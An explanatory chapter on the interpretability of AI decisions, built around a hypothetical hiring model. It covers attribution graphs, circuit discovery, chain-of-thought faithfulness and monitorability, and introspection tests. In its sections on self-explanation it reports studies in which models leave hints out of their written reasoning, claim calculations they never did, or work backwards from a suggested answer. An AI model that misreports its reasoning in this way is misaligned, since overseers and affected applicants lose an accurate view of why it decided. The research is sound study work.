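A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to another. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace these steps. The graphs provided much of the evidence about recall and rhyme in the previous section.

1. They train a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into a layer and predicts what comes out. Its features can therefore take the place of the layer's own units. In the version they use, a feature can also contribute to every later layer.

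2. They put these features into the model instead of the original units. The result is a replacement model, which does roughly what the original does but with parts that people can label.

3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement model's activations and the original's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word. The output now matches the original exactly.

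4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. Suppose "worked abroad" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to "attractive to other employers". It contributes 1.2. If "top grades" contributes 0.9 and an error term −0.3, the total is 1.8, and the later feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

5. They remove the parts that hardly affect the output, group similar features by hand and label the groups.

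6. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model and compare the effects with those that the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same answer as the original model in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They acknowledge that their method of intervention guarantees some of the agreement between features. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the method does not guarantee.

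The graphs capture only part of a model. Without the error terms, the replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next piece of text as the original in 50% of the cases tested. The test excluded cases that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The average error in rebuilding the layers' outputs was about 11.5% for this model, using 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million.

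Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on an output they could trace back to the prompt. They could trace 61% in one example graph, which they built with 10 million features. The rest began at error terms, which nobody can interpret. On a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each step, the same graph scored 80%. Simplifying a graph lowers its score. Another graph scored 87% on the lenient measure with 236 nodes, but only 58% after the researchers cut it to 27, which is closer to the number a person could take in.

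These scores do not measure how often a graph is worth reading. The closest figure is the success rate mentioned earlier, about a quarter of prompts, which is the researchers' own rough and subjective estimate. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues say their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect. The cases are good evidence that reasoning in a large model can be accessible, but they do not guarantee that the reasons for a given decision will be.

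When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore less reliable for tracing a long chain from the words of April's CV to her rejection than for tracing short steps.

Some failures have more specific causes, such as the freezing of attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with the correct one, 1945, as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" mainly because of a feature active on the text following option B. The graph left out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model had picked out that option using attention, which was frozen. Herbert might similarly learn from a hiring model's graph that a line about April's years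 abroad lowered her score, but not why the model had attended to that line.

Sometimes everything of interest is in the error terms. The researchers gave the model a request for malware written in odd capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the oddly capitalized words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had prompted the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind. Applicants with unusual CVs could present the same difficulty, and they are the applicants for whom Herbert most needs explanations.

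The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and its features for well-known people suppress them. When it answers a question about a famous athlete, part of the explanation is that the features for being unable to answer stayed inactive. Reason explanations often depend on such facts. If a hiring model stops counting a Yale degree in a candidate's favor when the CV mentions a bribe, the bribe is a disabler, and the feature it switches off will be missing from the graph. Researchers can find such features by comparing similar prompts, such as two CVs that differ only in the bribe, but they have to suspect the effect first.

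Finally, people sometimes mislabel features. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several when they had looked only at sample texts. For instance, they had taken a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to mean "a sum ending in 5". Nobody can check a feature against every possible CV, so a similar mistake in labelling a feature "will probably leave soon" could go unnoticed.

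### Two accounts of one network

Better tools would reduce all these errors. Another difficulty would remain even with perfect measurements, because more than one account can fit the same network. Take a network that shortlists applicants who have exactly one of two strengths. A is 1 for top grades, B is 1 for experience abroad, and both are otherwise 0. The network has four units:

u₁ = g(A + B)

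u₂ = g(A + B − 1)

u₃ = g(A − B)

u₄ = g(B − A)

It calculates u₁ − 2u₂ + u₃ + u₄ and shortlists anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with exactly one strength scores 2, and everyone else scores 0.

Suppose one researcher deletes u₃ and u₄. Applicants with one strength now score 1 and everyone else still scores 0, so every decision stays the same. She concludes that the network uses u₁ and u₂: each strength counts in an applicant's favour, but having both counts against them. Another researcher deletes u₁ and u₂, and every decision again stays the same. He concludes that each strength counts only if the other is absent.

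April has both good grades and experience working abroad. On the first account, this combination counted against her. On the second, nothing counted against her, because each strength only stopped the other from counting in her favor. The first explanation would lead Herbert to ask what is wrong with the combination, and the second would lead him to ask why good grades should lose their value when someone has worked abroad.

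Here, both researchers can correct their accounts with a further experiment. If either deletes their favoured pair from the full network and no decision changes, they will learn that the other pair does the same job and that the network uses both. In a large network with many overlapping ways of reaching an answer, researchers may not know which further experiment to try.

No experiment on the network can settle some other disagreements, such as the earlier one over whether a state stands for "will probably leave soon" or "highly qualified and from out of town".

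Researchers cannot test every possible procedure against every part of a large network, so they either find a part that matters and then interpret it, or propose a procedure and look for a part that carries it out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that the second approach generally misses procedures nobody thought of in advance. It also notes that different ways of carrying out the analysis can yield several distinct accounts of the same behaviour in a language model, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in this kind of work.

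How much this matters depends on the standard an account has to meet. The four-unit network has only four possible inputs, and the two researchers asked only whether their part reproduced the decisions. Using a model with more inputs and requiring the account to also predict the effects of many interventions would rule out far more candidates, although a larger network also has more candidates to begin with. Even when several accounts exist, some may be better than others, and they may all agree on the facts Herbert needs. If ten accounts of a model differ about its early layers but all include lack of experience as a reason that counted against an applicant, he can use that reason without choosing among them.

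### How hard the search is

Even when a good account exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved results about searches for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One such search is for a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network for a given input. A small circuit of this kind would be a good starting point for an explanation, because people could ignore the rest of the network.

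Finding a circuit by testing every subset of a network's units becomes impractical as the network grows. A network with 60 units has 2⁶⁰ subsets, and testing a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it, but under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can find one quickly in every case. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is harder still, because even checking one candidate may require trying every input.

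Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee finding even a circuit close to the smallest, under several definitions of "close". Their proofs also show that using networks with fewer layers does not remove the difficulty. They obtained similar results for finding the units whose removal would change an output, and for finding those whose activity, if copied from one input to another, would transfer the output too.

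They also found an easier search that is still useful. Its goal is a working circuit with at least one unit known to be essential to it, rather than the smallest working circuit. Researchers can start with the whole network and remove units one at a time until the output changes. The last unit they removed is essential to what was left, so they put it back and stop. This takes at most 60 tests for 60 units. The resulting circuit may include many units that do nothing, but researchers know at least one unit whose removal will break it.

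Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method, which also removes one component at a time. The method often finds something of interest because it is well suited to the easier problem. But its circuits may contain superfluous parts and may match the network only on the test data. The result can also depend on the order of removal. In the four-unit network, starting with u₁ and u₂ leads to the second account of April's rejection, while starting with u₃ and u₄ leads to the first.

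These worst-case proofs show that any fast method will fail on some networks, but those could be networks that nobody would ever train. A trained network might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs apply to the multi-layer networks described at the start, which are one component of today's language models. They also treat individual units as the parts, so they don't cover searches among features that an autoencoder has already found. For some of the hard problems, existing programs often do well in practice, because researchers can translate the problems into a standard logic puzzle that computer scientists have worked on for decades. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results should not paralyse attempts to interpret networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method,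 with provable guarantees, for finding circuits automatically.

Finding a circuit would answer only part of Herbert's question. It would identify which units produced April's rejection, but someone would still have to work out what those units represent.

### Passing or permanent

Pessimists think the gap will not close. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into the behaviour of AI systems, and blames a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. It cites the March 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind researchers that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading approach. Pessimists can add that reducing one obstacle can worsen another. Larger dictionaries of features leave less of a model unexplained but split its concepts more finely, and simpler graphs are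 easier to read but leave more out. No future instrument will distinguish between two accounts that agree on every possible measurement, and no fast method will find the smallest circuit in every network.

Optimists expect progress to come mostly from better tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped in April 2025 for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. There are reasons to expect progress, though they don't support that particular timeline. Ameisen and colleagues improved their graphs most by letting features contribute to all later layers instead of just one. In one example, this raised the share of influence they could trace back to the prompt from 37% to 61%, with the same number of features. Most of the failures they describe, such as the missing attention, come from simplifications they made for convenience and can identify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic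 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from more than a dozen organisations, likewise presents the gaps as a list of problems to work on.

Optimists can also point to parts of networks that people understand in detail. Rabiza discusses a study of the units that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classification network. The researchers, led by Nick Cammarata at OpenAI, set out to write down the rules these units follow and then build them into a new network from scratch. This is a demanding test because any mistake or omission could make the new units behave differently. But a curve is much easier to define than whatever makes a manager likely to leave.

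Interpretability research has provided some insight into how models work. Researchers have intervened on networks and changed a game-playing network's route or a language model's answer in the way they predicted. But results so far give no reason to expect complete accounts of large models soon, and theoretical limits make it unlikely that any method will ever be guaranteed to produce them for every network.

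Herbert needs only the few considerations that most affected the Network's decision about April, and a way to check them. Researchers could find the unit for "will probably leave soon", switch it off and see April move onto the shortlist without having read the other units. For reasons like this, the Network's internal processes seem to be inaccessible because researchers lack the tools to read them. It is much harder to assure April that nothing else counted against her, because researchers would have to rule out every reason they had not thought to look for.

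## Whether a model can report its own reasons

Suppose Herbert's company replaces the Network with a language model that reads CVs and recommends whom to shortlist. When the model rejects April, Herbert can ask it why, as he would ask a colleague, and it writes a clear paragraph about how soon she is likely to leave. If he could rely on such answers, researchers would not have to search the model's units, and inaccessibility would no longer be an obstacle for models that can write.

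How far Herbert can rely on a model's answer depends on how the model produced it. The model may have written the answer only because he asked, to explain a recommendation it had already made. Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and he could read that instead. Ideally he would get introspection, a report caused by the internal state it describes. The answer to his question could be introspective, but he can't tell from how plausible it sounds.

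### Explanations after the fact

A plausible explanation can be wrong even for a simple sum. As described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit separately.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. In the school method, the 1 carried over from 6 + 9 = 15 turns the 8 tens into 9. The attribution graph shows no such step. Even if the model did carry the 1 and the graph omits it, the reply left out the estimate.

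Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the method it used. The model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but it has to work out for itself how to get sums right without writing anything down, and nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method.

The model's reply justifies its answer, because carrying the 1 shows that 95 is correct, but it doesn't give the considerations that produced that answer. This does little harm in arithmetic, where anyone can check the sum, but Herbert can't check how long April would have stayed. If the model gives him a respectable argument for rejecting her, he can't know whether that argument had any part in the rejection.

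Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this problem affects every explanation a model writes about its own output. To produce the explanation, the software runs the model again, predicting one piece of text after another. If this second run has no access to the activations behind the first answer, it cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" and gives an example of the damage they can do. Lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited non-existent court cases. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which had generated them, and received a reply that the cases were real.

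The argument depends on the "if", and language models do have some access to their earlier activations. When a model writes a new word, attention lets it use both the earlier words and the numbers it computed for them. Some of what the model computed when it rejected April may therefore still be available when Herbert asks why. The model could in principle explain itself accurately, though a model trained to imitate human explanations may make little use of this information.

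Sarkar's practical advice is sensible either way. When asked for an explanation, a system could state that it cannot explain its own behaviour and instead offer arguments for and against its output. Herbert could use those arguments to test his own view of April, as long as he did not mistake them for the model's reasons.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its recommendation is more likely to reflect its actual reasons, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. A passage about April's likely departure can therefore influence the recommendation. But it may not, because the model may already favour rejection after processing the CV and then write an argument for it.

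Anthropic found that the reasoning Claude 3.5 Haiku writes out sometimes matches its internal computation and sometimes does not. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones, which included features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the problem included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

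The researchers needed a few hours to trace even a short prompt. Researchers who want to test thousands of answers use a faster method that doesn't require access to a model's internals.

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer, say B.

2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.

3. If the model now answers C, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

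The result is the share of changed answers for which the model acknowledged the hint. A few answers will change by accident, since any alteration to a prompt can change an answer, and in those cases the model has nothing to acknowledge.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they inserted cues such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers to hard reasoning questions, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

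Developers then began to train models to reason at length, and in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the cause. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models use hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

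Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training affected this rate more than its size did. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. In a separate study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

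These figures depend heavily on who or what does the checking. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about the user's opinion some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Ranking models by small differences would be unwise. Still, even the best model in Young's test left out the hint in about one case in ten.

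A keyword count also suggested that models' reasoning mentions hints much more often (about 87.5%) than their final answers do (about 28.6%). Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short, and the reasoning may mention a hint without attributing any influence to it. In either case, Herbert would learn more from the reasoning than from the final answer.

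### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation uses many numbers at once, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. When they repeated the usual test on three small models, the reasoning given for at least 80% of the changed answers did not mention the hint. They then examined this reasoning in other ways.

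One check was to replace the model's written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the text. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and the highest rate was 60%. Another check was to make the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning to see whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer.

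Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They drew 128 samples for each question and kept the n samples that followed the hint. If c of those mention it, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 20 samples follow the hint and 2 of them mention it. A single sample mentions it with a probability of 10%, but for eight samples the probability is 1 − (12 × 11) / (20 × 19), or about 65%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for one model reached almost 90% with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, or consisted of black squares next to an answer, extra samples made little difference.

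The contrast supports their view that some omissions result from selection, but it also suggests that others do not. Even a high figure would not help Herbert much, because he normally reads one explanation. If he asked for 16 and one mentioned a professor, he would not know to believe that one over the other 15.

A reason explanation may leave things out too, as long as it includes what mattered most. A hint can change a model's answer even if it mattered less than other considerations. If the model was almost undecided between B and C, a small influence would have been enough to change its answer, and the considerations it wrote down could still have mattered more. Hint tests do not measure how much the hint mattered relative to those considerations, so a low rate of acknowledging hints does not show that the rest of the reasoning is made up.

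Zaman and Srivastava's last argument is that a hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it. Researchers can, for example, give a model the original question together with the reasoning it wrote when it saw the hint. If the answer still shifts, part of the hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the effect did pass through it.

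Suppose a manager has left a note in April's file saying he isn't keen on her. The model writes at length that she is likely to leave, never mentions the note, and rejects her. That passage may have led to the rejection, in which case it gives one of the model's reasons. But the note made the model focus on her leaving, and it might have ignored the same fact about another applicant. Herbert needs to know about the note, whether it was itself a reason or only a cause, like the recruiter's headache.

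### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached its answer without it. A language model normally has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can take before it writes the next word. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from there. In the birth-year study described earlier, most models did little better than guessing when they could not write down the intermediate name, so for problems like this, some of the reasoning happens in the text.

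One would then expect a model to depend on its written reasoning in some tasks and not in others. Young describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues concluded that reading models' reasoning is an imperfect but promising way to oversee them. They warned that this form of oversight might be fragile, because it depends on how developers build their models.

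By the end of 2026, the amount of reasoning that models had to write down was shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down when the base model, the version trained only to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so developers try to reduce it anyway. Some changes to the architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), one of these is the looped design that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. A looped model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, so it can take more steps before writing a word.

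The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, sees the same trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than AISI expected.

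Herbert's case was never among the most favourable. A model may need many steps for a long proof, but it can form an overall impression of a CV in one reading. So even an older model might not need a paragraph about April's prospects, and a newer one needs it less.

### Tests of introspection

A model that reasons internally could still report on that reasoning if it could introspect. Models seem to know some things about themselves. For instance, they can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But a report must meet four criteria to count as introspective, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes from earlier work. Suppose Herbert's model reports that it was considering how soon April would leave.

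- The report must be accurate, so the model must have represented her departure.
- It must be grounded, meaning that the report would have been different if that state had been different.
- The influence must stay inside the model. If the model reads its own earlier text and infers what it must have been considering, it is doing what Herbert could do.
- The report must come from a representation of the state itself. A state that stands for "departure" might simply make the model write the word "departure", and this would tell Herbert nothing about what the model registers about itself.

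Researchers rarely know what a model is representing, so its reports about itself are hard to check. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by putting a known concept into the model. The researchers find the pattern of activity that corresponds to the concept, add it to the model's internal state, and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. In some trials, Anthropic's models described the concept correctly. After the researchers injected the pattern for text in capital letters, one model mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The paper cautions that it is unclear how these results translate to more natural conditions.

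*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the experiment on an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed earlier text and asked about it afterwards. At first, the probability of the answer "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so almost every reply would have been "no". Better prompts greatly improved the model's ability to detect injections. The finding also counts against the strongest version of Sarkar's argument, because a change in the model's earlier internal state affected what it later reported about that state.

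Such an effect might arise simply because disturbing a model makes it more likely to agree. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* controlled for this by keeping the visible text the same and varying where the injection occurred. The model's reports tracked the position of the injection. The study also found signs that, before it answers, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it, which might help explain why a model can detect a concept and still reply "no".

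Other experiments test whether a model can describe itself more accurately than an outsider can. Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so better than a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage for grammar. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

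Even a reliable concept detector would not give Herbert a reason explanation. He needs to know that April's departure counted against her, and how heavily, but these models reported only that a concept was present. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer in 2025. They trained language models to choose between flats, loans or holidays using randomly generated weights for features such as quiet and natural light. The models gave fairly accurate answers when asked how much each feature mattered to them, and further training made the answers more accurate. But a model may have learned that it generally values quiet without detecting what caused a particular choice, just as a recruiter may know that he cares about experience and not realise that he rejected April for another reason.

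### How well people do

Psychologists have compared people with outsiders in the same way. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked 128 students to judge a woman who was applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied her file, so that only some students read that she had excellent grades, for example, or that she had spilled coffee during the interview. By comparing the groups, they estimated how much each fact had affected the students' judgments. The students' own accounts of these effects were accurate for their judgments of her intelligence but generally not for their other judgments. Their accounts also closely resembled the guesses of people who knew only what kinds of facts the file contained.

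Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many such results in the same year. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all of them denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about causes, and are right when those beliefs happen to fit. Claude's account of how it adds is similar, since it consists of what people commonly say about sums.

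In choice-blindness experiments, people explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely explained why they preferred the face they had turned down.

Such findings support Zerilli's view that models' explanations need not meet a higher standard than people's. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, he and his co-authors worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Cameron Buckner, citing choice blindness, thinks people and neural networks would score similarly for transparency in an unbiased assessment.

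The argument works well against demands for every causal detail, which a reason explanation does not require. It is weaker as a defence of explanations that may be false. People do not always accept a recruiter's explanation. A court hearing a discrimination claim can compare how the employer treated similar applicants. A model is also much easier to test than a recruiter. Herbert's company can give the model April's CV again under another name or without the manager's note, whereas a recruiter cannot forget what he has read. It isn't unfair to ask more of a system when the extra checks are so easy to run, particularly if the same system judges every applicant.

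### Whether stated reasons guide later decisions

Peters objects that the reasons people give also regulate what they do next. Psychological evidence supports this. Participants who had explained choosing a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when Johansson's team later showed them the same pair. In another study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many adopted the opposite view, and the change often lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

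A separate explanation tool has no such effect on the program it explains. In Peters's example, a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the tool attributes a prediction to age because the two are correlated in the data. That explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it, whereas a human official's false explanation could become partly true.

Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people's explanations more transparent, and knew of no study comparing their accuracy with that of explanation tools. The benefit also applies only to later decisions. If a recruiter rejects April because of her race and sincerely blames her lack of experience, his efforts to be consistent may help the next applicant, or harm the next inexperienced one, but April still has a false explanation. The face experiments show that regulation can even entrench a mistake.

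The contrast with machines is less sharp for language models. Peters had in mind an explanation tool separate from the system that decides, like the language model attached to the Scorer. In Herbert's new system, one model makes the recommendations and explains them. If he keeps April's case in the conversation and submits another applicant, the model's explanation becomes part of the input for its next recommendation.

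The company could test whether stating a reason affects the model's later decisions. It could run two copies of the conversation, ask for an explanation of April's rejection in only one, and then give both copies pairs of applicants who differ only in how likely they are to leave. If likely departure counts for more in the copy that gave it as a reason, the stated reason is regulating later decisions, but if the copies behave alike, it is not.

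Regulation also means giving up a reason that no longer holds. Muhammad tested this on Claude Sonnet's answer about AI boyfriends and girlfriends by rephrasing the issue in morally loaded terms and introducing a hypothetical research finding that contradicted one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it did not clearly retract its earlier commitments. A recruiter would fail in the same way by conceding that April would probably stay but continuing to treat her as a likely leaver.

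Developers may be able to train models to follow their stated reasons more closely. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards written reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The training made reasoning and output more consistent in every setting tested. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand, it also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly just by stating it, so a high score does not guarantee that the stated considerations influenced the answer.

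This training ties a recommendation to the reasoning just before it, not to what the model told Herbert about another applicant last week. The company could carry a reason over to new conversations by adding it to the model's instructions for every later applicant. The managers would then have adopted "likely to leave soon" as their own rule, and applicants could ask them to defend it.

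## Reasons too complex or too unfamiliar for people to understand

Suppose researchers find every step from April's form to her rejection, check each one by intervention and write them down. Herbert could read the whole account and still not understand why the system rejected her. Baum and colleagues suggest that the reasoning might have too many parts, or parts too entangled, for people to hold in mind, or that it might use concepts people lack.

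They cite *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. That paper is about a hypothetical AI that is far more intelligent than people and only answers questions. The fact that people might be unable to understand such a system's reasons is no evidence that they can't understand a hiring system's.

The 40,000-rule edition of the Rulebook is too complicated for Herbert, while the one-rule edition relies on the unfamiliar categories G and H.

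### How much people can follow

Computer scientists call a model simulatable if a person can work out its output from a description of it. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) requires that the person be able to simulate and reason about the model's entire decision-making process in their head. It calls this a very strong constraint, which models can generally meet only if they have few features and the underlying relationship is simple.

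Selbst and Barocas list four properties that affect how easily people can simulate a model. In a linear model, each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. In a continuous model, a small change in an input never makes the output jump. The fourth property is the number of variables.

A model can do badly on all four and still be easy to simulate. For example, a system might reject everyone who answers "yes" to an odd number of the 20 questions on a form. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, whatever the other 19 are, but a person can predict the decision by counting the "yes" answers. The example also shows that someone can simulate a model without knowing its reasons. If April answered "yes" 11 times, it would be arbitrary to single out one of those answers as the one that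 counted against her.

With more complicated arithmetic, eight variables can already be too many. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

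price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other formula added terms for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants had to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. People can understand the longer formula, since anyone could add up its terms with pen and paper. But few can do that in their heads, and a rough sense of what the model usually predicts seems to have been a better guide.

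Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting a mistake. The researchers invented an apartment with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. This is too high, because the model does not account for how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause. In their last experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. A complete description could similarly distract Herbert from something odd in April's application that he would otherwise notice.

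Herbert might do better with a short list of the main reasons, but that works only if a few reasons largely determined the decision. Suppose a system considers 1,000 facts about April and gives them all equal weight. If 520 count against her and 480 count in her favour, she loses by 40. A list of five of the 520 would cover less than 1% of what counted against her, and any other five would be just as good. No short list would represent all these facts, even though Herbert might understand each of them.

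Some patterns of decisions have no short description of any kind. Each of the 1,048,576 possible forms could be accepted or rejected, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible patterns. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are fewer than 2^50,001 texts of up to 10,000 characters, or roughly four pages. Even if every text described a different pattern, fewer than one pattern in 2^998,575 would have a description that short. A complete account of a system's reasoning would let someone work out all its decisions, so for nearly all patterns the account would have to be longer than 10,000 characters.

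A useful hiring system is unlikely to follow a pattern like that. If it learns from a few thousand past applicants and then does well on new ones, there must be some regularity for it to learn. That regularity may still be far too complicated for Herbert to understand.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

Mathematical proofs make it possible to study complexity on its own, because every step is open to view. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to answer a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². They asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue without any triple being all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

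Individual steps in the argument are easy. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue. If 12 is blue as well, then 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². The program follows such consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and then moves on to another case. The complete proof takes up about 200 terabytes. At 25 characters a second, a person would need about 250,000 years to read it. A computer has checked the proof, so mathematicians can be confident of the result, but they can't tell from the proof why the limit is 7,825.

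Other machine-made proofs are short. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

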